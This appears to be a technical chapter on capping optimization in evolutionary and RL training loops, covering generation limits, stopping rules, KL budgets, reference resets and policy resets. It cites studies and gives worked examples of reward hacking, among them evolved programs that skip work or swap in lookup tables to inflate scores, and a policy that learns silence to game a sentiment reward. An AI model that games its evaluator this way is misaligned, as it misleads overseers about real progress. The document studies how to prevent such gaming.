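Early generations usually bring the largest improvements. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) evolved programs that help planning software find optimal plans, with 100 iterations for each planning domain. In every domain, most of the improvement came in the first five iterations. But the best program appeared at iteration 50 or later in all but one domain, and at iteration 99 in one of them. A limit of five iterations would have lowered scores only a little, but it would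 have missed the best program in every domain.

Pelleriti and colleagues found that the median run reached its best score about halfway through its budget on programming contests and three-quarters of the way through on mathematical problems. In the spot-instance search, the best program came from iteration 389 of 400.

Tuning a program's numerical settings can sometimes easily achieve the late gains instead. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned settings such as step sizes and cooling rates with a standard method called Bayesian optimization. With only 24 evaluations per program, the tuning matched or beat the full run's final score for 13 of 15 programs. On one geometry problem, it reached 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full run.

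This suggests stopping code rewrites early and then tuning chosen constants in the code. Tuning still selects on the same score, so it can also overfit. But it can't delete a validity check or replace a compiler with a lookup table, because it changes only those constants.

No single limit suits every loop. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues compared ways to divide a tenth of the full budget among runs when the task was a scheduler for language-model servers. EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, gains level off after about three rounds.

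### Many short runs

*Evolution or Illusion?* also contains the strongest objection to a generation limit, which is that a developer can obey any limit and still find rare exploits by starting more runs.

Oved and colleagues gave every run 200 iterations. In one of these runs, AdaEvolve produced a program that scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload and scored 21,277, about four times the highest earlier result.

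Only two of the forty runs found this exploit, so a developer who picked one run at random would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, or about a 15% chance with three runs. All forty runs had the same number of generations, and a shorter limit would not have helped much. AdaEvolve reached its best expected score with runs of only 40 iterations.

A smaller version of the exploit would have been harder to notice. OpenEvolve's best scheduler completed two workloads and skipped about 45 transactions in the third. It scored 4,973, compared with 4,386 for EvoX's best program, which scheduled every transaction.

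If each new program has the same small chance of containing an exploit, only the total number of programs matters, and five runs of 40 iterations are as likely to find one as a single run of 200. The number of generations in a run matters when an exploit needs several edits in sequence, each of which has to survive selection before the next. A cap should therefore count both the number of generations and all the candidates that competed, including those in runs that the developer threw away.

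Oved and colleagues recommend many runs partly because the runs expose flaws in the evaluator. That works if someone examines the winning programs. Otherwise, the extra runs just make it more likely that the developer will deploy a program that exploits one of those flaws.

Counting tokens, which Oved and colleagues recommend for comparing costs, would not be a good substitute here because a longer prompt raises the token count without adding a competing candidate.

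### Stopping when held-out results get worse

Developers can stop a run when its results indicate a problem, instead of choosing the number of generations in advance. One sign is a growing gap between the selection score and a held-out score. In the C compiler run, the gap was 10 points for the real compiler and 97 points for the lookup table, so developers using this rule would have caught the exploit as soon as it appeared.

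But the gap can also widen without harm, so a fall in the held-out score is a better reason to stop. When Pelleriti and colleagues used private tests to check 30 combinations of search system and contest problem, both the public and private results had improved in 9. In another 9, the public score had risen but the private result had got worse, falling by more than 200 rating points in three of them. In the remaining 12, the private result had not changed, so stopping would only have saved money.

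The losses depended more on the problem than on the search system. On one problem, three of the four systems did worse on the private tests. Pelleriti and colleagues report the change from the starting program to the final one, so it is unclear whether stopping earlier would have prevented these losses.

A stopping rule based on held-out results needs a good second test, and each decision based on that test makes its later results less independent. A fixed cap on generations doesn't need a second test, so it still works when every available test has the same blind spot, as with the missing transactions. However, the exploit may still appear before the cap is reached.

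Asking the model to check its own work for reward hacking is less dependable. Zhao and colleagues had the model review its run whenever the visible score improved. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

### Stopping when progress stalls

Another option is to stop when new candidates no longer bring worthwhile gains. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, do this with results that most loops already record. In each round, their method compares the new candidate with the current one on every validation task. The difference X is 1 if only the new candidate solves the task, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. Each comparison multiplies a running total by

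1 + λ(ε − X)

where ε is the smallest average gain worth another round and λ sets how strongly each comparison counts. The loop stops when the total reaches 1/δ. Yin and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.05, so the threshold is 20.

Suppose there are 200 tasks and λ is 0.4. Each unchanged task multiplies the total by 1.004, so a round with no changes multiplies it by about 2.2. Four such rounds are enough to stop the loop. A newly solved task multiplies the total by about 0.6, which delays the stop.

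The method starts a new total in every round, so early successes don't hide a later stall. The largest total also shows roughly when the stall began, and the method returns the version from just before then. On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, the method stopped at round 4 of 40 and returned the version from round 1. That version answered 82.43% of unseen questions correctly, compared with 82.00% for the full run. Stopping early reduced token use by 91.6%.

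On one benchmark, the full run ended with a reward-hacking update, and the method stopped before reaching it. This was partly luck, because the real gains ran out first. The comparisons come from the same validation tasks used to select candidates, so a successful exploit looks like progress and keeps the loop going.

Its guarantee is also modest. While worthwhile gains continue, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ rounds, which with these settings is 20 rounds, or half of the SearchQA budget.

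### A theorem about early stopping

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that a stopping rule can avoid overoptimization if its users know how wrong the score could be. The proof applies to environments with finitely many states and actions. It treats each policy as a point η, whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. It treats each reward function as a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

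The angle between two reward functions measures how much they disagree. At 0°, they rank all policies in the same order. The rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the score and the true objective.

The reasoning needs only a little trigonometry. Suppose training moves the policy at an angle φ to the score's direction. The score then rises at a rate proportional to cos φ. The true objective could point up to θ further away, in which case it changes in proportion to cos(φ + θ). This becomes negative when φ + θ passes 90°, or equivalently when cos φ falls below sin θ. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

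(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R‖

Here J is the expected score, and ‖R‖ is the fastest rate at which any policy change could raise it. If θ is 30°, training stops when the score is rising at less than half that rate.

The possible policies form a shape with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the score fastest until it reaches a face, then turns and follows the face. Each turn takes it further from the original direction, so gains slow down, and the true objective may start to fall.

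The proof makes two important assumptions:

- The bound θ has to be correct. If the real angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.
- The gain per unit of distance has to shrink with every step. If so, the rule picks the policy on the training path with the best worst-case result. If not, it still prevents the true objective from falling but may stop at a worse point.

In simulations of small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With the stopping rule and the correct angle, this never happened. However, the rule lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it stops as soon as any objective within the angle could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The losses were smaller when the angle θ was small.

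Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward. For a loop that evolves programs, nobody has a reliable estimate of θ or an obvious equivalent of the distance between policies. A sudden exploit also makes the score rise quickly, which is a reason to continue under this rule. In the theorem's terms, the move from a real compiler to a lookup table would mean the bound on θ had been too small.

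### New runs that start from old winners

Even a strict limit on the number of generations in each run doesn't limit accumulated optimization if the next run starts from the last winner. Developers have a good reason to reuse winners, because it can produce better results. In *AlgoEvo* (2026), a system that evolves algorithms, every run that started from an earlier design for the traveling salesman problem beat the corresponding run that started from scratch. The average tour was about 3% shorter (4.808 versus 4.961).

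Some systems begin with a pool of earlier programs. In experiments with *TurboEvolve* (2026), the programs in the full pool were so strong that new runs mainly refined them. Removing the top 20% of programs left more room for improvement.

Poudel and colleagues also restarted their search for cache-compression rules from earlier results. The first version scored 76.9 on their benchmark, the second 83.0 and the third 83.6. A limit on the length of each run would have allowed all three, even though each new run started from results selected in the one before.

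The table shows how much this matters for a limit of ten generations per run, with eight candidates in each generation.

| Procedure | Total candidates | Generations behind the winner | Most nats possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 80 | 10 | 12.0 |
| Forty separate runs, keeping the best | 3,200 | 10 | 14.8 |
| Three runs, each starting from the last winner | 240 | 30 | 36.1 |

Every run in the table obeys the limit. The forty separate runs try the most candidates, so they are the most likely to find a rare exploit that takes one edit. The three linked runs allow far more accumulated selection with fewer than a tenth as many candidates, and are better suited to finding an exploit that takes many edits.

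A limit can cover linked runs if every program carries its own generation count. A new program's count is one more than its parent's, and the program keeps that count when someone copies it into another run. If a program combines two parents, its count should be one more than the higher of theirs. The developer also needs the total number of candidates scored across the linked runs, including those in discarded branches.

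This record is incomplete when information moves between runs without a copied program. SOAR fine-tunes its model between searches, so a program with a count of zero could come from a model shaped by earlier winners. People can also carry information across. After their third version leveled off and their fourth did badly at stronger compression, Poudel and colleagues redesigned the search with different signals, guided by published research. None of the five original signals remained in the final version. Its starting program already scored about 91.2, and evolution added only 0.2 points. By generation count this program was new, but the team had used the failures of four earlier versions to decide what to change.

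## Limits on total divergence from the base model (KL budgets)

Limiting the number of generations doesn't limit how far a model diverges from its base model, because a loop can change a model a lot in one round or very little in twenty. When a loop trains a model's weights, developers can limit the divergence directly by setting a KL budget for the whole run. They estimate the KL divergence by averaging ln π(x) − ln π₀(x) over outputs x sampled from the current policy π, where π₀ is the base model, and stop training once the estimate reaches a set number of nats.

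Developers more often use a KL penalty than a budget. The penalty reduces the reward by β times the KL divergence. (This β is unrelated to the β in the overoptimization curves.) A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas a budget caps the divergence however large the reward is.

A penalty also needs an anchor, the policy from which it measures divergence. In a loop of several rounds, the anchor can stay at the base model or move each time to the policy that the previous round produced. Moving the anchor can remove the limit on total divergence.

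### What a moving anchor does

In each round, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

(average of r(x) under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward and π_ref is the anchor. To find the best π, take the anchor's probability for each output, multiply it by exp(r(x)/β), and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. Call the result π*. The expression above then simplifies to

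β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Since β ln Z doesn't depend on π and a divergence is never negative, the best policy is π*. Solving a round fully therefore multiplies every output's probability by exp(r(x)/β) and rescales.

If the next round uses that policy as its anchor, it multiplies by exp(r(x)/β) again. After K rounds,

π_K(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(K · r(x)/β)

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives that K rounds of training with KL penalty β, each anchored to the previous round's policy, give the same policy as a single round anchored to the base model with penalty β/K. Ten rounds therefore amount to one round with a tenth of the penalty. The result assumes that every round trains to its optimum with the same reward. Real training usually stops short of that, so an actual run may move only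 part of the way toward the policy the formula predicts.

Suppose 1% of a base model's answers contain an exploit, the exploit adds 1 to the reward, and β is 0.5. Each round then multiplies the odds of the exploit by e², or about 7.4.

| Round | Share of answers with the exploit | Nats from the previous policy | Nats from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
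| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.02 | 4.56 |

If the anchor were fixed at the base model, every round would have the same solution, so the share would stay at 6.9% no matter how many rounds the loop ran.

The divergence from the previous policy is a misleading measure here. It never exceeds half a nat, and it falls in rounds 4 and 5 because the exploit has already spread almost as far as it can. That fall could be mistaken for a sign that the loop is settling down safely.

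A fixed anchor also leaves total divergence uncapped. If the exploit added 3 to the reward instead of 1, one round anchored to the base model would raise its share to 80%, the same as three rounds with a moving anchor. A whole-run budget of 0.5 nats would limit the exploit's share to about 22% in both cases. Keeping it below 10% would require a budget of about 0.14 nats.

### Why the rounds don't add up

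The divergences of the first three rounds sum to 0.84 nats, but the policy is now 3.2 nats from the base model. This may seem to contradict the chain rule, which implies that the divergences of the selection steps in a lineage sum to at least the total divergence.

The chain rule applies to a sequence of choices that all remain part of one history. Each step's contribution is an average over the histories that the loop actually produces. The rule doesn't apply across rounds of training, because an answer from the third policy is a single draw from that policy and doesn't include draws from the first two. The divergence reported in round 1 is an average over that round's answers, few of which contained the exploit.

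One can split the total correctly by averaging every round's change over answers from the final policy:

KL(π₃ ‖ π₀) = average under π₃ of [ln(π₁/π₀) + ln(π₂/π₁) + ln(π₃/π₂)]

The three parts are 1.54, 1.24 and 0.42 nats, for a total of 3.20. Round 1 made the exploit seven times as likely, which added only 0.08 nats of divergence at the time because the exploit was still rare. The same change accounts for 1.54 nats in the final policy, where four in five answers contain the exploit.

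The sum of per-round divergences can also be higher than the total divergence from the base model. If a policy moves away from the base model and then returns to it, the sum is positive but the total divergence is zero. A developer therefore can't calculate the total from a log of per-round divergences, and needs to keep the base model and measure against it.

### Simple behavior fits in a small budget

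Staying close to the base model only helps if the model's unlikely outputs are safe too. A language model learns to imitate people, but it can't rule out everything that people would never do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what this means for a KL limit. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

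Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could predict human behavior. The imitator gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^−L, so shorter programs count for more. Adding some code to a program that predicts people well can produce one that predicts normal human behavior until a particular event that has never happened before, and then predicts whatever maximizes the reward.

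If the added code takes Δ bits, the longer program has 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Past data can't change this ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the reward-maximizing plan a probability of roughly 2^−Δ. An agent that switches to that plan therefore adds only about 0.69Δ nats to its KL divergence from the imitator. With 100 bits of added code, the switch would add about 69 nats, whether the agent then followed the plan for an hour or a year.

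More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as data is added, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows extremely slowly.

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy of Mixtral played a student in a chat, and they used reinforcement learning to train a policy to play the teacher. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a small sentiment model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the policy was designed so that its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a set limit. They had first tried an ordinary penalty, but it no longer held the policy back once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all.

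With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which the sentiment model gave a neutral score of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more reward, into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence.

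A 10-nat budget was too small for the policy to make the change in spacing or leave every reply empty, but it used nearly all of that budget to say as little as it could. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and rated the untrained Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

A budget of ten nats is not especially loose, since picking the best of 60,000 answers uses about that much. It allows a policy to always produce a behavior that the base model would produce in one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher kept answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data. If they are right, the policy moved further from human behavior than from Mixtral.

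With a total budget of 10 nats, longer conversations contained as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones. With 20 nats, they contained a larger share. In both cases, the longer conversations had lower divergence per token, so someone who set the limit per token would have judged them safer. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise thinking in terms of total divergence.

The experiment has only six usable runs and a crude reward. It also doesn't test one step of the theory, that reward-maximizing behavior tends to be simple. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded here. But the experiment does show that a strictly enforced whole-run budget can still permit a plainly worse policy.

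Their proposed fix is a more cautious base model. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of human behavior assigns it, and with the remaining probability it would ask a person for help. If the true account is among the plausible ones, a budget measured from this model also limits divergence from actual human behavior. Nobody has a practical way to build such a model, and some of its caution would also rule out useful behavior.

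### Rare answers with enormous scores

A tiny budget can also fail if a few answers have extremely high scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values, among the base model's answers, become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero.

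The proof constructs a policy that produces extreme answers slightly more often than the base model. For a high score t, the policy raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t. The average score rises by about c, since a gain of t occurs in a fraction c/t of answers. If the base model scores above t with probability q, the policy's KL divergence from the base model is at most about (c/t) · ln((c/t)/q) nats.

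Suppose the base model's probability q of producing an answer with reward above t is 1/t², which is heavy-tailed. To raise average reward by 10 with t = 1,000, the policy has to produce such answers 1% of the time instead of once in a million, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires only 0.00015 nats. If q instead falls exponentially, as e^−t, the gain requires about 10 nats at either threshold. A higher threshold still means the policy needs fewer extreme answers, but they are so much rarer in the base model that the divergence stays about the same.

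In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves like the base model almost all the time, so the true value barely improves however high the average score goes. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. They think the independence assumption is probably false in practice. A reward model's preference for long answers would violate it, for example, if length also affected quality.

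To see which case applies to real reward models, they tested two, built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used the Starling model to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. Only Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous, and these matter less because a trained language model rarely writes such strings.

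They also ran an automated search for strings that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring string got 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but Llama 2 was so unlikely to write it that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. For these two models, such strings are not a worthwhile way to get around a KL limit.

The measurements cover the whole score rather than its error, and both reward models are now old. Scores from other evaluators could well have heavier tails. For example, a measured speedup has no natural maximum, and the transaction-scheduling exploit scored far above every earlier program. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the problem. A developer training a model on speedups could cap the reward at the largest speedup that seems physically possible.

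### The dispute over reference resets

Despite the effect shown in the example, several research groups recommend moving the anchor to the current policy, which is called a reference reset. They argue that a fixed anchor also holds back real learning.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. As the model moved away from the anchor, the KL term came to dominate the training objective, and the updates got smaller. When they extended the first run without changing the anchor, the model's results on Codeforces programming problems collapsed. They then moved the anchor to a recent copy of the model, cleared the optimizer's stored state, and continued training. After eight runs with several such resets, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

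It is hard to tell how much of this came from moving the anchor. Resetting the optimizer alone could have helped, and some runs also used new training data, a changed reward or more samples per problem. The KL penalty was also very weak (β = 0.0001), so even a single round with a fixed anchor, if optimized fully, could move the model almost any distance from that anchor.

The team treated the reward as reliable because software checked the answers. But in the third run, the model started repeating its answers without stopping, and they had to repair the reward by adding a penalty for answers that never end.

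The logic puzzles show why a large divergence might be desirable. The original model did badly even on easy arithmetic puzzles because it wrote its answers in a box, as in mathematics papers, instead of between the required tags. Suppose it had used the tags 1% of the time. Training it to always use them would require a divergence of 4.6 nats, the same as raising the exploit from 1% to 100%, so a budget tight enough to block the exploit would also have blocked this improvement.

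Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a mathematical reason for resets. They construct a problem in which the base model finds the best answer at least one time in six, but standard reinforcement learning makes that answer exponentially rare before it recovers, even while the average reward rises. With so few good answers to learn from, training takes exponentially many steps. Penalizing divergence from a fixed anchor doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer has almost disappeared.

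With a moving anchor, the penalty can be strong in every round because small improvements accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round comes close enough to its optimum, then on most prompts the policy keeps producing the best answers at least half as often as the base model did. It also approaches the highest possible reward in a reasonable number of steps.

This result depends on the reward being correct, because the "best" answer in the theorem is whichever one scores highest. In the example above, that is the exploit, so the theorem guarantees that training will not lose the exploit and that the loop will reach it efficiently.

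Ackermann and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to a flawed evaluator. They used an imperfect reward model to train models to summarize Reddit posts, then scored the results with a larger gold model, as in the 2022 overoptimization experiment. They moved the anchor every 200 steps.

| Model | Wins with a fixed anchor | Wins with reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
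| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A win means the gold model preferred the summary to a human-written one. By the formula above, five rounds of resets with β = 0.3 should lead to the same policy as a fixed anchor with β = 0.06. Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings. The imperfect reward was about the same at that point, as predicted, but the gold score was much higher with resets. Lowering β on a schedule while keeping the anchor fixed gave only part of the benefit.

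So the resets must have changed how the model got there. Ackermann and colleagues think that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the model causes a large drop in score. In their runs, the later part of each round moved the policy toward flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. Their mathematical argument for this assumes a simpler policy than a language model, and they warn that an evaluator could also be wrong in some flat regions. A small change in wording wouldn't expose an exploit in such a region.

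Resets also did less well in the second set of experiments, which used general instructions with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. Replacing a fixed anchor with resets raised the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for the smallest model, but lowered it from 27.6% to 27.1% for the middle one and from 52.8% to 49.2% for the largest. Penalizing steep gradients directly, with no KL term, was better for all three.

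In the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) instead prefers to keep the base model as the anchor, warning that moving it changes what the divergence means. Verma describes a failure in which the reward keeps rising, the divergence from the anchor grows without bound, and a held-out score falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma's preferred remedy is to strengthen the penalty or stop earlier. This advice comes from a catalog of failed runs rather than a controlled comparison, and it isn't fully consistent, since the same chapter's summary recommends moving the anchor about every 100 steps.

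Huang and colleagues use the anchor to keep each round of training manageable, and a recent policy works best for that. Verma uses it to keep the model within the range where the reward is trustworthy, so the anchor has to stay in that range. One policy can't serve both purposes over a long run, but developers can anchor the penalty to a recent policy and still measure divergence from the base model to decide when to stop. This takes some memory for the extra copy and one more pass over a sample of outputs.

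When the divergence jumps and results stop improving, *Scaling Up RL* recommends resetting the anchor, while Verma recommends tightening the penalty or stopping. If the reward reliably checks the answer, a reset risks little more than wasted computing time. With a learned reward model or a judge, the same symptoms may mean that the policy is producing outputs the evaluator can't score reliably, and a reset would then remove the penalty that was limiting its drift.

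### Setting the limit from data

None of this determines how large the budget should be. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) gives a way to calculate a limit from a stated tolerance for harm. The method limits the probability ratio instead of the KL divergence. With a limit of 5, no output can be more than five times as likely as it was under the original, trusted policy.

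For rare exploits, a ratio limit is much stricter than a KL budget. A ratio limit of 5 keeps a 1% exploit at or below 5%, and it also keeps the KL divergence at or below ln 5, or 1.6 nats. But a KL budget of 1.6 nats would let the same exploit reach about 50%, because the budget applies to an average and a policy can use all of it on one kind of output. A ratio limit also blocks the heavy-tailed strategy, which had to make some answers 10,000 times as likely in the example above.

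The method works as follows:

- Sample outputs from the trusted policy and record which ones break a rule, such as containing a false claim.
- Train a new policy in any way, and choose the highest acceptable rate of violations.
- For a given ratio limit, estimate the new policy's violation rate by giving more weight to the recorded outputs that it would produce more often.
- Start from a very low limit and raise it until the estimate, plus a safety margin, reaches the acceptable rate.
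- When the policy is in use, randomly reject some of its outputs so that the rest obey the limit.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 recorded outputs break the rule, and the new policy strongly favors all 10. A ratio limit of 4 would allow violations in about 4% of outputs. If the acceptable rate were 5%, the method would choose a limit slightly below 5 to leave room for the margin.

Starting with a strict limit and raising it matters because a developer who instead tried many limits and picked the loosest one with an acceptable estimated violation rate would tend to pick one whose estimate was too low by chance. Prinster and colleagues require every stricter limit to pass as well, and prove that this keeps the expected violation rate within the tolerance for a finite sample. In tests on designing biological sequences, a moderate limit also improved the search, because it wasted fewer evaluations on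 sequences that couldn't work.

The guarantee covers only the kind of violation that was recorded. If the labels come from the evaluator that the loop is exploiting, they will contain its errors. The trusted policy must also produce enough violations to measure. An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 outputs will probably be missing from a sample of 1,000, though the ratio limit still keeps it from becoming common. The method also assumes that a given output stays equally harmful over time.

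Ratio limits are simpler to combine across rounds than KL divergences because they multiply. If a loop treats each round's result as the next trusted policy, three rounds with a limit of 5 allow a total ratio of 125, which is enough to raise an exploit's probability from 1% to 100%. To keep the total at 5, each of the three rounds needs a limit of about 1.7. This is the same moving anchor problem, but with ratio limits the developer can calculate the total in advance.

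### Loops that never change the model

In loops that evolve programs or prompts, the model's weights stay fixed. Its divergence from the base model is therefore always zero, so a budget has to measure something else.

Developers can also apply a KL budget to prompts, because a model with a fixed prompt is a policy. They can sample answers using the evolved prompt and compare the answers' log-probabilities under the evolved and original prompts. The average difference estimates the KL divergence that the new prompt has caused. This only requires software that reports the probability of a given text. But a useful prompt can also cause a large divergence, as the prompts that accumulated category names in Yang and Shi's experiment must have done.

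KL budgets are harder to apply to programs. One could use the best-of-n bound for each generation, add up the bounds along the lineage, and cap the total. This limits how much selection pressure the loop applies, but not how the program changes as a result.

Edit distance, the number of characters changed since the starting program, is easy to compute but a poor measure of divergence. The mutation that switched off cache compression deleted only a few characters, while a legitimate rewrite can change every line. The probability that the model would write the program from the task description has a similar flaw. Long programs are all extremely improbable, and a short exploit can be one of the likelier things for the model to write. As with the silent teacher, simple bad behavior requires little divergence from the base model.

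Comparing what the programs do is more informative. A developer can run the original and evolved versions on the same inputs and count how often their decisions differ. For the spot-instance scheduler, this would be the share of moments when the two versions choose differently. KL divergence is of little use for deterministic programs because it becomes infinite at the first disagreement.

However, a cap on the share of changed decisions does not restrict which decisions change. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a policy maximizes reward under such a cap, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the original policy is perfectly trustworthy. If the scheduler were allowed to change 5% of its decisions, it would make the changes that raise the score most, including any that exploit the simulator.

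The remaining option is to track and limit particular traits, such as the number of transactions a program completes, the size of its cache or its running time. If an evolved scheduler completes one transaction where the original completed 100, a limit on that trait stops it at once, whatever its score. Such limits work only for traits that someone thought to measure, and at that point it is usually simpler to add the requirement to the evaluator.

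## Periodic resets to the base model

A KL budget stops training before the model has moved too far. A policy reset lets the model move, then undoes the change by discarding the trained weights and starting the next round from the base model. (A reference reset, despite the similar name, keeps the trained weights and moves only the anchor of the KL penalty.)

If nothing else passes between rounds, resets stop selection from adding up. Thirty generations of eight candidates then amount to at most one best-of-240 draw, or 4.5 nats, instead of accumulating up to 36 nats.

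But a loop that passed nothing on would only repeat its first round, so real loops nearly always carry something over. Selection can accumulate in at least six places:

| Place | Example | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A policy trained against a reward model | Reloading the base model |
| Context | Earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt | Starting a new session |
| Training data | Answers from earlier policies that the evaluator approved | Sampling new answers from the base model |
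| Evaluator | A judge that is itself a product of earlier rounds | Restoring the original judge |
| Archive | A database of high-scoring programs | Keeping only the starting program |
| Written notes | Advice that the model saved for later rounds | Deleting the notes |

A policy reset clears only the weights.

### Four rounds with and without resets

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested policy resets in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They followed the design of the 2022 gold-model experiment, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. The base model was a 410-million-parameter language model they had already fine-tuned on example answers.

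Each of the four rounds had three steps:

- The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair.
- The team trained a new proxy on these preferences, always from the same initial checkpoint.
- Reinforcement learning optimized a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

The policy in the third step could start from the base model, from the last round's policy, or from an interpolation that averages the weights of the last round's starting and final policies. Wolf and colleagues ran most settings with eight random seeds, but one of the settings with resets had only four.

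In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the base model, and ended below zero. With resets, the fourth round's gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, although some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Runs that started from the previous round's policy did much worse. They overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, because after so much optimization the policy's answers varied too little for further training to improve them. Runs that combined the preference data in the same way but reset the policy improved in every round, so a better reward model was not enough to repair an overoptimized policy.

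Interpolation came in between. Its average gold score rose steadily, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover. It did better with the larger proxy, and Wolf and colleagues think it could match full resets after more rounds.

The comparison changes both the starting weights and the reference point for the KL penalty, because the penalty in the interpolated runs was measured from the new starting weights. The penalty was so weak that changing its reference point probably made little difference.

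### Preference data that survived the reset

The reset runs improved from round to round even though the policy always started from the same weights and trained for the same number of steps, so the improvement must have come from the proxy. The first proxy trained only on the base model's answers. Later proxies also trained on optimized policies' answers, labeled by the gold model, which included the kinds of answers that earlier proxies had overrated.

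Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the proxy's training data: the newest preferences alone, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and all rounds pooled. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that advantage comes from having more data, since the pooled set was four times as large as the others by round four. Training the proxy also takes more compute as the pooled set grows.

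What survived the reset therefore helped only because the labels came from the gold model, which defined the true objective in this experiment. If human judges failed to recognize the same exploit as the proxy, every new proxy trained on their labels would reward it, and each reset policy would learn it again.

Resets also make training less flexible, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. Their four rounds took 24,000 steps of policy training, but the final policy was trained for only the last 6,000. It therefore cannot learn anything that takes more steps than that, however good the proxy becomes.

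### Partial resets

Interpolation keeps some of the earlier training. With η between 0 and 1, it sets

next start = (1 − η) · last start + η · last policy

Starting from the last policy is the special case η = 1.

Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, keeps a running average of the model's weights during training. At each reset, the average replaces the current model, and the base model replaces the average. In tests that included a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, it reached higher rewards with less drift in the same number of steps.

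The two methods look similar but limit drift differently. Suppose each round of training moves the weights one unit further in the same direction. The table gives the distance from the base model at the end of each round.

| Start of the next round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | None |
| Interpolation, η = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | None |
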